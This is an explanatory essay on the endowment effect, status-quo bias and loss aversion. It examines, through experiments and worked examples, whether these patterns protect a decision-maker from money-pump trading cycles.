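# The endowment effect and status-quo bias as barriers to money pumps

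## What are the endowment effect, status-quo bias and a money pump?

The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Status-quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is the current state. Both are findings of behavioural economics, which borrows from psychology. The money pump comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It is a series of trades, each accepted willingly, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The endowment effect makes people turn down the trades a money pump needs, though it may itself seem irrational.

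### The endowment effect

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist they know who bought some good Bordeaux years ago at about $10 a bottle. A bottle would now sell for $200 at auction. He occasionally drinks one, but he will neither sell any nor buy another at that price.

On the textbook view this is odd, because he should buy if a bottle is worth more than $200 to him and sell if it is worth less. Thaler named the pattern in a 1980 paper, which already included a wine collector. *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics* (Barberis, 2018) recounts that the collector was a colleague who would not sell a bottle for $100.

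The selling price, or willingness to accept (WTA), is the least an owner would take for a good. The buying price, or willingness to pay (WTP), is the most a non-owner would pay for it. The wine lover's selling price is above $200 and his buying price is below $200. He neither buys nor sells at any price between the two, and that range is his no-trade band.

A narrow gap between his buying and selling prices would need no special explanation. His twelfth bottle may be worth slightly more to him than a thirteenth would be, so at some prices he would sensibly keep twelve and buy no more. But the gap also appears when both prices are for a single item, and it is wide. In classroom markets for coffee mugs, Kahneman and colleagues found that median selling prices were about twice median buying prices.

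The cleanest demonstration of the endowment effect doesn't involve prices. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) compared three similar groups of students at the University of Victoria. He gave each of the 76 students in the first group a coffee mug, which they kept beside them while they filled in a short questionnaire. The experimenter then offered to swap any student's mug for a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate. Students who wanted to swap held up a piece of coloured paper marked "trade", and the experimenters made the exchange on the spot. The 87 students in the second group started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. The remaining 55 started with nothing and chose one or the other.

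| Starting point | Students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

The choices of the students who started with nothing show roughly how tastes divided without ownership. If tastes alone had decided who swapped, about 33 of the 76 mug owners and about 49 of the 87 chocolate owners would have done so. In each group, about eight or nine did. Swapping took no effort and involved no money, so neither haggling nor a shortage of cash can explain why so few swapped.

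In a second test, Knetsch gave 41 students at Simon Fraser University two small chocolate bars each and asked for the smallest sum they would take for the pair. He gave 39 others two dollars each and asked how many bars they would want in return. The students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, compared with about $0.90 for those who started with cash.

### Loss aversion and status-quo bias

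The usual explanation starts from a reference point, the state from which a person counts gains and losses. A student holding a mug sees a swap as losing a mug and gaining chocolate, while a student holding chocolate sees it as losing chocolate and gaining a mug.

Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, point out that researchers have used "reference point" to mean both what a person currently owns and what he is used to consuming. These can differ. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning is used to having one, but doesn't yet own that day's paper as he walks up to the news-stand. Munro and Sugden think current holdings are the more natural reading when a person faces a series of offers to buy and sell over a fairly short time, as anyone facing a money pump does.

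Loss aversion means weighting a loss more than an equal gain. The extra weight is usually written as λ (lambda), a number greater than 1, which Kahneman and colleagues put at about 2 for small or moderate sums of money. Suppose a student in Knetsch's classroom has a base value, before any extra weight on losses, of $5 for the mug and $6 for the chocolate. With λ at 2, if she holds the mug, a swap brings a gain of 6 and a loss of 2 × 5 = 10, so she keeps the mug. If she holds the chocolate, a swap brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 2 × 6 = 12, so she keeps the chocolate. She would swap only for something worth more than twice what she has. On this account, the one student in ten who did swap had a strong taste for the other good.

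Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman in which owning a pen seemed to make it harder to give up but no more appealing. Half of a class of 63 received pens, and then the whole class ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness. The pen owners ranked pens no higher than their classmates did. But when offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 percent of the owners chose the pen, compared with 24 percent of the others.

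Status-quo bias is a pattern in what people choose, and loss aversion is one proposed cause of it. If people give double weight to the drawbacks of leaving the current state, they will tend to stay. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), who named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found it even in questions that did not present the options as gains and losses, such as the choice of a car's colour. They concluded that loss aversion could not be its only cause. Other causes they discuss include switching costs, the effort of thinking the matter through again, attachment to money already spent, and fear of regretting a change.

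In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia. He then asked whether they would swap it for one minted in the other city if doing so took no significant time or effort. Over 85 percent chose to keep their own coin. Loss aversion cannot explain this choice, because nobody loses anything by swapping one quarter for another. Gal attributes it to inertia, the tendency to keep things as they are unless there is a motive to change them.

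Gal thinks that, for most goods, adding a penny to one of two equally valued options would often fail to change a person's choice, because people's valuations are vague. For example, someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from roughly $3 to $7, and would then refuse both to sell the mug at $6 and to buy one at $4.

There is evidence that vagueness does not fully explain the endowment effect. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for a range of buying prices instead of a single price, from what they would definitely pay to what they would definitely not pay, and did the same for selling prices. The entire buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal replies that such ranges do not measure the kind of vagueness he has in mind.

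The endowment effect may not need loss aversion either. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, derive it from a model of people who are unsure how to trade one good off against another and who choose cautiously. The effect appears in their model even when gains and losses count equally.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a story set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate already has the offer of A. She prefers A to B, because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh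 the difference in prestige, so her preferences are cyclic.

The dean tells her that C might be available and hints that he wants money. She prefers C to A, so she slips him $20 and exchanges A for C. He then mentions B, which she prefers to C, and she pays another $20 for it. Finally he brings up A, which she prefers to B, and she pays $20 more. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at C again. He never lied to her, and each payment got her something she preferred to what she had.

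She judged every offer as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. If she had known about all three offers in advance, she could have reasoned backwards from the last one. She would have seen that taking B would lead her to pay for A, leaving her with A and less money, and she prefers C to that. She would then have stopped after the first trade. She would not have been pumped, because she would have paid $20 for a contract she likes better than her original one.

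Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the simple version but describes another that it does not block. In the dean example, the dean first asks for a small payment to let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A. She knows she would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. One step earlier, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her choice at the start is between paying to keep A and ending up with B, and if the payment is small enough, she prefers to pay. She pays at once for the contract she already holds, even though she knows what the dean would offer if she refused.

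An agent need not be irrational if it loses money only because a trader knows more than it does, so Gustafsson builds foreknowledge into his definition. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it was facing.

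Both versions assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed while she trades. Gustafsson stipulates this for all his cases. The candidate who preferred C to A at the start still prefers C to A when she is holding C.

They also depend on a strict preference always being worth some payment, however small. Gustafsson calls this Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, and he states it with the help of a "souring". A souring of an option X, written X−, is an option just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as leaving it a dollar poorer. The principle is then:

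> If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring X− that it also strictly prefers to Y.

Without the principle, an agent could have circular preferences but never want a preferred option enough to pay for it, so the dean would get nothing.

### When the ranking depends on what one owns

An agent with an endowment effect need not break the second assumption. If the other good is attractive enough to outweigh the loss of the current one, the agent can normally make a small payment as well and still prefer to swap. But the agent does break the first assumption. Knetsch's students ranked the mug above the chocolate if they held a mug and below it if they held chocolate, so a student who swaps may then find that her ranking has reversed. Munro and Sugden note that a few minutes of ownership were enough to produce this effect in Knetsch's experiment. They also cite work by Loewenstein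 and Adler in which people failed to predict how a change in what they held would change what they preferred.

To a decision theorist like Gustafsson, this looks inconsistent, because which of two goods is better should not depend on which one a person already has. Gustafsson counts outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference, because otherwise any behaviour could pass as consistent under a fine enough description. Someone could reply that the ranking never really reverses, since keeping a mug and acquiring one are different outcomes, but that reply works only for those who already think it reasonable to mind giving things up.

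But it is hard to see how the dean could make money from Knetsch's students. The shortest possible pump has two steps, from mug to chocolate and back, with a payment somewhere on the way. It needs a person who prefers the chocolate while holding the mug and the mug while holding the chocolate. The students' preferences also depend on what they hold, but they shift towards it rather than away from it. Munro and Sugden observe that the two-step cycle is the exact opposite of the pattern in the experiments. In longer cycles too, they argue, every step is a move away from the current state, and status-quo bias impedes every such move. The bias does not rule these moves out, however, and a student offered something she values at three times her mug will still swap.

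## Why does a gap between selling and buying prices stop a cycle of trades?

A student who swaps her mug for something much better may later swap that for something better still. If her base values stay fixed, a series of such trades can never lead back to the mug and leave her poorer, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof for constant loss aversion

Suppose each good has a fixed base value to the agent, and money counts at face value. Let G be the total base value of what the agent gains in a trade, and L the total base value of what it gives up, including any fee. The agent accepts only if G is at least λ × L.

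1. Since λ is greater than 1, λ × L is greater than L whenever the agent gives anything up. So in every accepted trade, G is greater than L.
2. The total base value of the agent's holdings therefore rises by G − L, which is at least (λ − 1) × L.
3. After any number of accepted trades, the total is higher than it was at the start.
4. A money pump would return the agent to the same goods with less money, so the total would be lower than at the start. No series of accepted trades can do that.

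The agent is safe no matter how many goods there are, what prices the trader names or in what order he makes his offers. It needs no foresight and can judge every offer as if it were the last, as the dean's candidate did. The factor λ may differ from one good to another, provided it never falls below 1, and a twelfth bottle of wine may be worth less than the first. But a given collection of goods must always have the same total value to the agent, however the agent came to own it.

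Suppose a mug has a base value of 6 and λ is 2 for both money and mugs. The agent will buy at a price p only if 6 exceeds 2 × p, so it pays less than 3. It will sell only if p exceeds 2 × 6, or 12. A trader who sells the agent the mug and then buys it back therefore loses more than 9 each cycle. If the agent did not count ordinary spending as a loss, it would pay up to 6, and the trader would lose more than 6 each cycle. This narrower gap, with a selling price twice the buying price, is closer to what Kahneman and colleagues found in their mug markets.

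A gap in the other direction, with the buying price above the selling price, would expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent gave gains double weight and losses their face value. It would pay up to 12 for the mug and sell it for anything above 3. A trader could repeatedly sell the agent the mug for just under 12 and buy it back for just over 3, making almost 9 each round until the agent ran out of money.

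### How much inconsistency the gap absorbs

The proof also works when λ is 1, meaning that the agent gives losses no extra weight. If its base values are fixed, such an agent accepts only trades that it gains from, so nobody can pump it either. The proof therefore shows that constant loss aversion does no harm. To see whether it protects an agent, we need one whose valuations are inconsistent to begin with.

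The dean's candidate had preferences like this, since each contract looked better to her than the last. In an invented example, three goods are arranged in a circle, and an agent values whichever one it holds at 10 and the next one at 13. No fixed base values could produce this, because each good would have to be worth 1.3 times the one before it, which would make the first good worth about 2.2 times itself.

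Without loss aversion, the agent trades around the whole cycle and will pay a fee of up to 3 for each swap. With λ at 2, a swap brings a gain of 13 and a loss of 20, so the agent refuses even when the swap is free. If the next good looks worth 2.5 times the one in hand, the gain is 25 and the loss is 20 plus twice the fee, so the agent accepts any fee below 2.5.

| How the next good compares with the one held | Highest fee per swap without loss aversion | Highest fee per swap with λ = 2 |
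|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as valuable | 3 (9 a round) | Refuses to swap |
| 2.5 times as valuable | 15 (45 a round) | 2.5 (7.5 a round) |

So the agent is safe if no good looks worth more than λ times the one it holds. A trader can't exploit it by using more goods and smaller steps. With ten goods, each seen as worth 1.3 times the last, the agent's valuations are inconsistent by a factor of nearly 14 over the whole cycle. It still refuses every swap, because each one must by itself make up for a loss that counts double.

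One unattractive swap in the cycle doesn't always protect the agent, though. If the ratios are 2.5, 2.5 and 1.7, the agent pays up to 2.5 for each of the first two swaps but refuses the last, because it offers a gain of 17 for a loss of 20. The trader can get the last swap accepted by adding a little over 3 in cash, and he still finishes almost 2 ahead. If the last ratio were 1.3, he would have to add more than 7 and would lose more than 2 on the round.

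### Preferences that move with the reference point

Munro and Sugden treat the problem more generally, without base values. They give the agent a separate set of preferences for each reference point. Judged from any one reference point, these preferences are of the usual kind: they rank every pair of options, they contain no circles, and they favour having more of each good over having less. Two further conditions connect the preferences at different reference points. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in what the agent holds changes its preferences only slightly. The other is weak acyclicity:

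Suppose a chain of trades leads from x to y, and the agent finds each trade acceptable given what it holds at the time. Then, when the agent holds y, it does not strictly prefer x to y.

An agent with orderly preferences at every reference point could still trade in a circle, because each trade moves the reference point and changes which preferences apply. Ordinary consumer theory has a similar difficulty, since a shopper's choices might be consistent in every pair and still form a circle of three or more. Economists rule this out with the strong axiom of revealed preference. Munro and Sugden note that Paul Samuelson defended the axiom in 1950 by arguing that a consumer who broke it would be open to a money pump. They present weak acyclicity as the same condition, extended to reference points that move, and conclude that money-pump arguments have no force against their theory.

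### Does weak acyclicity assume what it should prove?

That conclusion follows very easily because weak acyclicity is nearly equivalent to immunity from pumps. Suppose a trader leads the agent from x back to the same goods with less money. The agent now strictly prefers x, since x is the same with more money, and weak acyclicity forbids this. Now suppose instead that weak acyclicity fails, so that a chain of trades leads from x to y and the agent, holding y, strictly prefers x. By continuity it will also accept x minus a small sum, so the trader can pump it. The objection is therefore correct as a matter of logic. The important question is whether there is any independent reason to think that people with an endowment effect satisfy weak acyclicity.

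Munro and Sugden's main explanation is that status-quo bias impedes every step of a cycle. But the bias can be too weak to prevent a trade, as it is for the agent that sees the next good as 2.5 times as valuable as the one it holds. They also suggest that people who take part in markets would learn not to have preferences that others could exploit, but they present this only as an expectation.

A note in their paper contains a better reply. Suppose the agent values a trade by adding up the values of the changes in each good, measured from what it currently holds. Suppose also that each further unit gained adds less value than the one before, and each further unit lost subtracts more. Such preferences always satisfy weak acyclicity. For example, suppose gaining one mug is worth 3, gaining two at once 5, losing one −6 and losing two at once −14. Gaining two mugs one at a time and then losing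 both together is worth 3 + 3 − 14 = −8. Gaining two together and then losing them one at a time is worth 5 − 6 − 6 = −7. In any order, the values of changes in a good that cancel out add up to less than zero. In a full cycle, the changes in every traded good cancel out, so at least one trade must have a negative value, and the agent refuses it.

None of those assumptions is about cycles, so the argument does not assume its conclusion. But it holds only if each further unit of loss hurts more than the last. Psychologists usually assume the opposite, diminishing sensitivity, and Munro and Sugden show that cycles can then occur.

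### A formula with a hidden ranking

Munro and Sugden also give a formula that satisfies weak acyclicity. For two goods, the value of a bundle x to an agent that holds r is

> u(x, r) = A(r) × [γ₁ r₁^(ρ−β) x₁^β + γ₂ r₂^(ρ−β) x₂^β]^(1/β)

The γs are fixed weights that represent the agent's tastes and add up to 1. A(r) is a positive scaling factor that doesn't affect the agent's choices. Economists call such functions CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because one number determines how readily the agent replaces one good with another. Here that number depends on β while the reference point is fixed, and on ρ once the reference point has adjusted to the agent's trades. Both β and ρ are below 1, and ρ is at least as large as β. If they are equal, the agent's current holding doesn't affect the comparison, so there is no endowment effect.

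Behind these shifting preferences there is a long-run ranking that does not depend on r at all:

> v(x) = [γ₁ x₁^ρ + γ₂ x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Munro and Sugden show that whenever the agent will swap y for x, the long-run value v(x) is at least as high as v(y), and strictly higher if ρ is greater than β. Long-run value therefore has the same role here as total base value in the proof for constant loss aversion. Every accepted trade raises long-run value, so no series of trades can lead back to the start with less.

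For example, suppose the taste weights are equal, ρ is 0.5, β is −1, and the agent holds 40 coffee pods and 40 tea bags. It wants at least 20 tea bags for 10 pods, although about 11.4 would be enough to keep its long-run value unchanged. After trading 10 pods for 20 tea bags, it holds 30 pods and 60 tea bags, and will give up only about 9 tea bags to get the 10 pods back. A trader who makes both trades with the agent loses about 11 tea bags.

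This margin depends on the size of the trades. The formula has no kink at the current holding, so the agent's buying and selling rates converge as trades get smaller. A patient trader dealing in tiny amounts could obtain the 10 pods for little more than 11.4 tea bags and return them for nearly as many. Munro and Sugden point out that such an agent will move step by step along a path that stays very close to its starting level in the long-run ranking. The agent never falls below that level, so the trader gains nothing, but he also loses almost nothing by trying. Loss aversion as economists usually model it does have a kink at the current holding, so the gap remains even for small trades.

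### Why status-quo bias alone is not enough

Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, prove that status-quo bias rules out cycles as long as the menu stays the same. They use an axiom from Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, under which an agent that would choose y from a menu keeps y when it already holds y and faces that same menu. Such an agent therefore switches at most once.

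But someone running a money pump offers one swap at a time, so the agent chooses between only two options at each step. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) describes an agent with three options. When all three are available, it always keeps the one it has. When only two are available, it swaps y for x, x for z and z for y, but never the reverse. This agent keeps what it has in six of the nine situations where it has a real choice, and it satisfies the status-quo axiom. It still trades in a cycle if someone offers the three swaps in turn.

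When the agent holds y, however, it keeps y if both x and z are on offer but gives it up if only x is. Another of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms forbids this. It requires that an option the agent would choose from a large menu still be acceptable when other options are removed. Apesteguia and Ballester show that, under the full set of axioms, the agent leaves its current option only for one that is higher in a single fixed ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked but has no cycles. The agent therefore cannot trade in a cycle, even when the offers come one by one.

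Bossert and Suzumura prove a more general result. Ties aside, if an agent's moves never form a cycle, some fixed and complete ranking places every option it moves to above the one it left. They first join the agent's moves into chains, which never contradict one another because none closes into a cycle. They then use a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 to fill in the rest of the ranking. So to claim that an agent satisfies weak acyclicity is in effect to claim that its trades follow such a ranking. That is a substantial claim, and a preference for the status quo does not establish it unless the agent is also somewhat consistent from one menu to the next.

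### Safe without being consistent

An agent's trades can always move it up a ranking even if it sometimes turns down a trade that would move it higher. Most of Knetsch's students kept whichever item they started with, the mug or the chocolate, so most of those who started with the lower-ranked item failed to swap it for the higher-ranked one. They broke the standard rule that choices should follow a single ranking, but a trader still had no way to exploit them.

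Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show how far apart safety and consistency can be. They define invulnerability to money pumps formally and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which concerns making the most of the opportunities on offer. Behaviour can meet both requirements, they find, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To get back to choices that follow a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle, they have to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism. (The sure-thing principle says that if you would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it before you know.)

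Gustafsson is more optimistic about what money pumps can prove. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he defends them against the reply that a rational agent could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse, are open to money pumps under general conditions. This is compatible with Cubitt and Sugden, who claim only that some inconsistent behaviour is safe. But each kind of inconsistency has to be examined separately, because the safety of an agent with an endowment effect doesn't show that agents who depart from the standard theory in other ways are also safe.

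An agent can also come close to being pumped without completing a cycle of trades. Suppose the earlier agent, with 40 pods and 40 tea bags, can exchange them for either 30 pods and 70 tea bags or 29 pods and 72 tea bags. It chooses the 30 and 70. But once it holds them, it prefers the 29 and 72 and will give up a little tea to switch. It has then given up tea to get a bundle it had turned down when it could have had it without that loss. Weak acyclicity permits this because the agent never returns to its original bundle.

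Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, proposes a stricter condition meant to exclude this kind of regret. If the agent would swap x for y when holding x, it must rank y at least as high as x from every other reference point. He shows that a surprising number of theories fail this condition, including cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, and any theory in which more is better and all indifference curves are smooth. Munro and Sugden's formula is among those that fail.

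Under constant loss aversion with fixed base values, if a swap of x for y is acceptable to an agent that holds x, it is acceptable from every other reference point as well. The agent judges the swap most harshly when it holds x, because everything it would give up counts as a loss, weighted by λ, and everything it would receive counts at face value. From another reference point, some of what it gives up may reduce a gain rather than create a loss, and some of what it receives may offset a loss.

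## Which kinds of attachment to holdings still allow a losing cycle?

Constant loss aversion protects an agent from losing cycles because a collection of goods keeps the same base value however the agent came to own it. The standard model of loss aversion in behavioural economics, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991), does not assume this. It lets the value of a good depend on how far the good takes the agent from the reference point, and some agents that fit the model will trade in a losing cycle.

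### Tversky and Kahneman's assumptions

The model makes three assumptions about how preferences shift when the reference point moves. Suppose an agent is choosing between a bundle with 7 packets of coffee and one with 5 packets but more of something else.

- Loss aversion: if the reference point rises from 5 packets to 7, the bundle with 7 becomes relatively more attractive, because taking the other one now means a loss.
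- Diminishing sensitivity in gains: if the reference point rises from 0 to 4, both bundles are still gains. The difference between 5 and 7 looks larger from 4 than from 0, so the shift can only favour the bundle with 7.
- Diminishing sensitivity in losses: if the reference point rises from 8 to 20, both bundles are still losses. The difference between 5 and 7 looks smaller from 20 than from 8, so the shift can only favour the bundle with 5.

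The assumptions are simplest when the agent scores a trade by adding up a separate value for the change in each good. Kahneman told Munro and Sugden that he and Tversky had started from this additive version. If v(w) is the value of a change w in one good, with v(0) = 0, loss aversion means that v(w) is less than −v(−w) for any gain w. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit gained adds less value than the one before, and each further unit lost subtracts less.

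### A cycle that loss aversion does not stop

Munro and Sugden give an example with two goods and three bundles: x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (3, 1). The first number in each is the amount of good 1. The agent values changes as follows.

| Change | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Gain of 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Loss of 1 | −13 | −10 |
| Loss of 2 | −14 | −18 |

These values satisfy all three assumptions. Each loss outweighs the gain of the same size by 1, and in both columns the second unit matters less than the first.

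Suppose the agent holds x and a trader offers y. The agent would gain one unit of good 1 and lose one of good 2, which scores 12 − 10 = 2, so it accepts. Moving from y to z is the same trade and also scores 2. Moving from z back to x means losing two units of good 1 and gaining two of good 2, which scores −14 + 17 = 3. The agent therefore accepts all three trades and ends up holding x again.

| Agent holds | Score for swapping to x | Score for swapping to y | Score for swapping to z |
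|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 2 | −5 |
| y | −4 | – | 2 |
| z | 3 | −4 | – |

The agent's ranking from any single holding looks consistent. From x, for example, it ranks y first, x second and z last. An experiment like Knetsch's would not reveal the problem either, because the agent prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, whichever bundle in the pair it starts with.

The cycle works because the agent measures gains and losses afresh after every trade. It gains two units of good 1 separately, and each counts as a first unit, for a total gain of 24. It then loses both at once, and because the second unit adds only 1 to the loss, the total loss is 14. Loss aversion guarantees that losing two units together hurts more than gaining them together pleases, but not that it hurts more than gaining them one at a time pleases. On good 2, the agent loses two units separately for 20 and regains them together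 for 17, so it ends 3 behind. Over the whole cycle it is 7 ahead by its own scoring, though it has gained nothing.

A trader can profit from this by charging a fee for each trade. Suppose the agent counts each dollar it pays as a loss of 2. It will pay just under $1 for each of the first two trades and just under $1.50 for the third, so it loses almost $3.50 a round. In the additive version only changes matter, so becoming poorer doesn't make the agent more careful, and the trader can continue until the agent's money runs out. Munro and Sugden consider this feature unrealistic in ordinary markets too, because someone who found it worthwhile to swap a little of one good for another at the market price would keep making the same swap until he had none of the first good left.

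### How much diminishing sensitivity a cycle needs

Losses in this example outweigh equal gains by only 6 to 11 percent, whereas selling prices in the mug markets were about double buying prices. If losses counted double, no amount of diminishing sensitivity could produce a cycle of three bundles with two goods. The small trades would have to make up for the double weight on one good, and the return trade for the double weight on the other. The cycle would therefore need more than 2 × 2 small trades for each return trade, so at least five.

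With milder diminishing sensitivity, a cycle needs many more trades. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) uses an agent that values a gain of n mugs at n and a gain of m dollars at m^0.8, and gives losses of either twice the weight. This agent will sell a mug for anything above about $2.38, so a trader could buy 2,000 mugs from it one at a time for $2.40 each, for a total of $4,800. The agent would pay up to about $5,620 to buy 2,000 mugs in a single purchase, because large payments hurt less per dollar than small ones. The trader could then sell the mugs back all at once for $5,600 and make $800. With 1,024 mugs or fewer, this method would earn the trader nothing.

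A losing cycle is still possible with realistic levels of loss aversion, but it can be very laborious. The trader also has to wait after each trade for the agent's reference point to move to its new holding. If Munro and Sugden's agent kept x as its reference point, it would accept y and then refuse z.

### Do people's losses of goods diminish in this way?

The cycle depends on diminishing sensitivity to losses. If each unit lost hurt as much as the one before, no series of gains could make up for a loss-averse agent's later loss of the same quantity.

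Munro and Sugden doubt that diminishing sensitivity in losses belongs in a theory of trade, because it explains none of the effects they review. Loss aversion explains the gap between buying and selling prices and people's reluctance to swap, and diminishing sensitivity in gains helps to explain some subtler effects of the reference point. Diminishing sensitivity in losses comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of choices between gambles, where it explains why people take risks to avoid a loss.

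Diminishing sensitivity also suggests, oddly, that a shopper whose income fell slightly would cut back on only one good and keep buying the usual amount of everything else, because one larger loss would hurt less than many small ones. In 2001 Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people do this or that diminishing sensitivity causes cycles. If such cycles were common, they argue, goods would circulate endlessly, slowed only by transaction costs.

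Psychologists had found cycles of another kind in choices between lotteries. Tversky reported systematic ones in 1969 and attributed them to people ignoring small differences in probability. Munro and Sugden point out that Tversky's subjects gave small steps too little weight compared with one large step, whereas an agent with diminishing sensitivity gives them too much.

Munro and Sugden concede, however, that dropping the troublesome assumption on its own would be ad hoc, because the same psychological idea supports diminishing sensitivity in gains. Masatlioglu and Ok add that every numerical estimate of the model they know of shows some diminishing sensitivity. They regard constant loss aversion as too restrictive, because in the additive version it means that a person never tires of getting more of a good. This objection is weaker against an agent with fixed base values. Such an agent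 can value each extra bottle of wine less as its cellar fills, and selling a bottle and buying it back doesn't reset that decline.

### Regret without a cycle

Diminishing sensitivity in gains cannot produce a cycle by itself, but it can still cost an agent money. Suppose Masatlioglu and Ok's agent has no mugs and no money, and can choose either a mug and $100 or $103 alone. It values the mug and $100 at 1 + 100^0.8, or about 40.8, and the $103 at slightly less, so it gives up $3 for the mug.

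Once the agent has the mug and the $100, someone again offers it the $103 in exchange. It accepts, because losing the mug counts as −2 and gaining $3 counts as 3^0.8, or about 2.4. The extra $3 counts for more than it did at the start because the agent now measures it from the $100 it already has, not as part of a $103 gain. The agent would even sell the mug for $2.38, which would leave it with $102.38 when it could have had $103 at the start.

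Sagi's condition, under which a swap that is acceptable from the current holding must be acceptable from every reference point, rules out this kind of regret. Apesteguia and Ballester state it formally:

> If x ≽_y y, then x ≽_s y for every s.

Here x ≽_y y means that the agent ranks x at least as high as y when it holds y. The condition must also hold for strict preference. The mug owner breaks the condition because it prefers the $103 when it holds the mug and $100, but not when it holds nothing. An agent that satisfies the condition never wants to undo a choice between two options once the chosen one has become its reference point.

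Sagi's condition also rules out losing cycles, so it is at least as strong as weak acyclicity. Suppose a chain of acceptable trades leads from x to y. The condition implies that each trade in the chain is also acceptable when judged from y. The agent's ranking from y contains no circles, so it places y at least as high as x, as weak acyclicity requires.

Sagi's condition is strictly stronger than weak acyclicity, since Munro and Sugden's smooth formula satisfies weak acyclicity but allows regret, which Sagi's condition rules out. The formula allows regret because its indifference curves, which join bundles the agent ranks equally, are smooth.

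An agent with a smooth indifference curve at its current holding has a single exchange rate for very small swaps. It accepts any such swap at a better rate and refuses any at a worse one. Under Sagi's condition, any swap it accepts must also be acceptable to it from every other reference point, so its exchange rate at that holding must be the same from all of them. If this is true at every holding, the reference point makes no difference and there is no endowment effect.

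An endowment effect that never leads to regret needs indifference curves with kinks, like the one loss aversion produces at the current holding. But a kink isn't enough, because cumulative prospect theory has one and still allows regret.

| Preferences | Can a losing cycle occur? | Can regret occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant loss aversion with fixed base values | No | No |
| Munro and Sugden's smooth formula, with an endowment effect | No | Yes |
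| Additive, with diminishing sensitivity in gains only | No | Yes |
| Additive, with diminishing sensitivity in gains and losses | Yes, for some values | Yes |

Sagi shows that some other reference-dependent preferences also rule out losing cycles. So does one of Masatlioglu and Ok's models, in which the agent scores options on several criteria and leaves its current option only for one that does at least as well on all of them. If several qualify, it takes the one with the highest total. Switching therefore never lowers the total, so the agent never has reason to go back.

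### Does foresight help?

So far the agent has considered each offer on its own, without looking ahead. Munro and Sugden assume this kind of myopia throughout, so their traders ignore how a trade will change their reference point and therefore their later preferences.

Suppose instead that the agent in their example knows it will be offered y, then z, then x for a fee, and knows how its preferences will change. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it held z, it would pay the fee and take x. Accepting z while holding y would therefore leave it with x and less money, which it would consider worse than y while holding y, so it would refuse z. Accepting y at the start thus means keeping y, which scores 2, so the agent accepts y and makes no further trades.

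An agent that knows which offers are coming can still complete a losing cycle if it mispredicts its own preferences. Suppose it knows all three offers but expects its present ranking to last. Holding x, it ranks z last, so it takes y and expects to refuse z. Once it holds y, it ranks z first and x last, so it takes z and expects to refuse x. Once it holds z, it pays to get x back, which completes the cycle. The experiments by Loewenstein and Adler suggest that many people mispredict their preferences in this way.

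Gustafsson's reply to foresight is the upfront money pump, in which the dean first asks for a payment to let the candidate keep contract A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed it to improve on an earlier pump in which the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses. The earlier pump also works on an agent with foresight and fixed circular preferences, but only if the agent trusts that it would choose rationally later even after an irrational choice, and critics doubt that it should. The upfront pump doesn't need that assumption, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing. If the agent's preferences always survive a difference of one cent, a longer version with about a hundred million possible offers makes it pay over $1,000,000 at the first offer.

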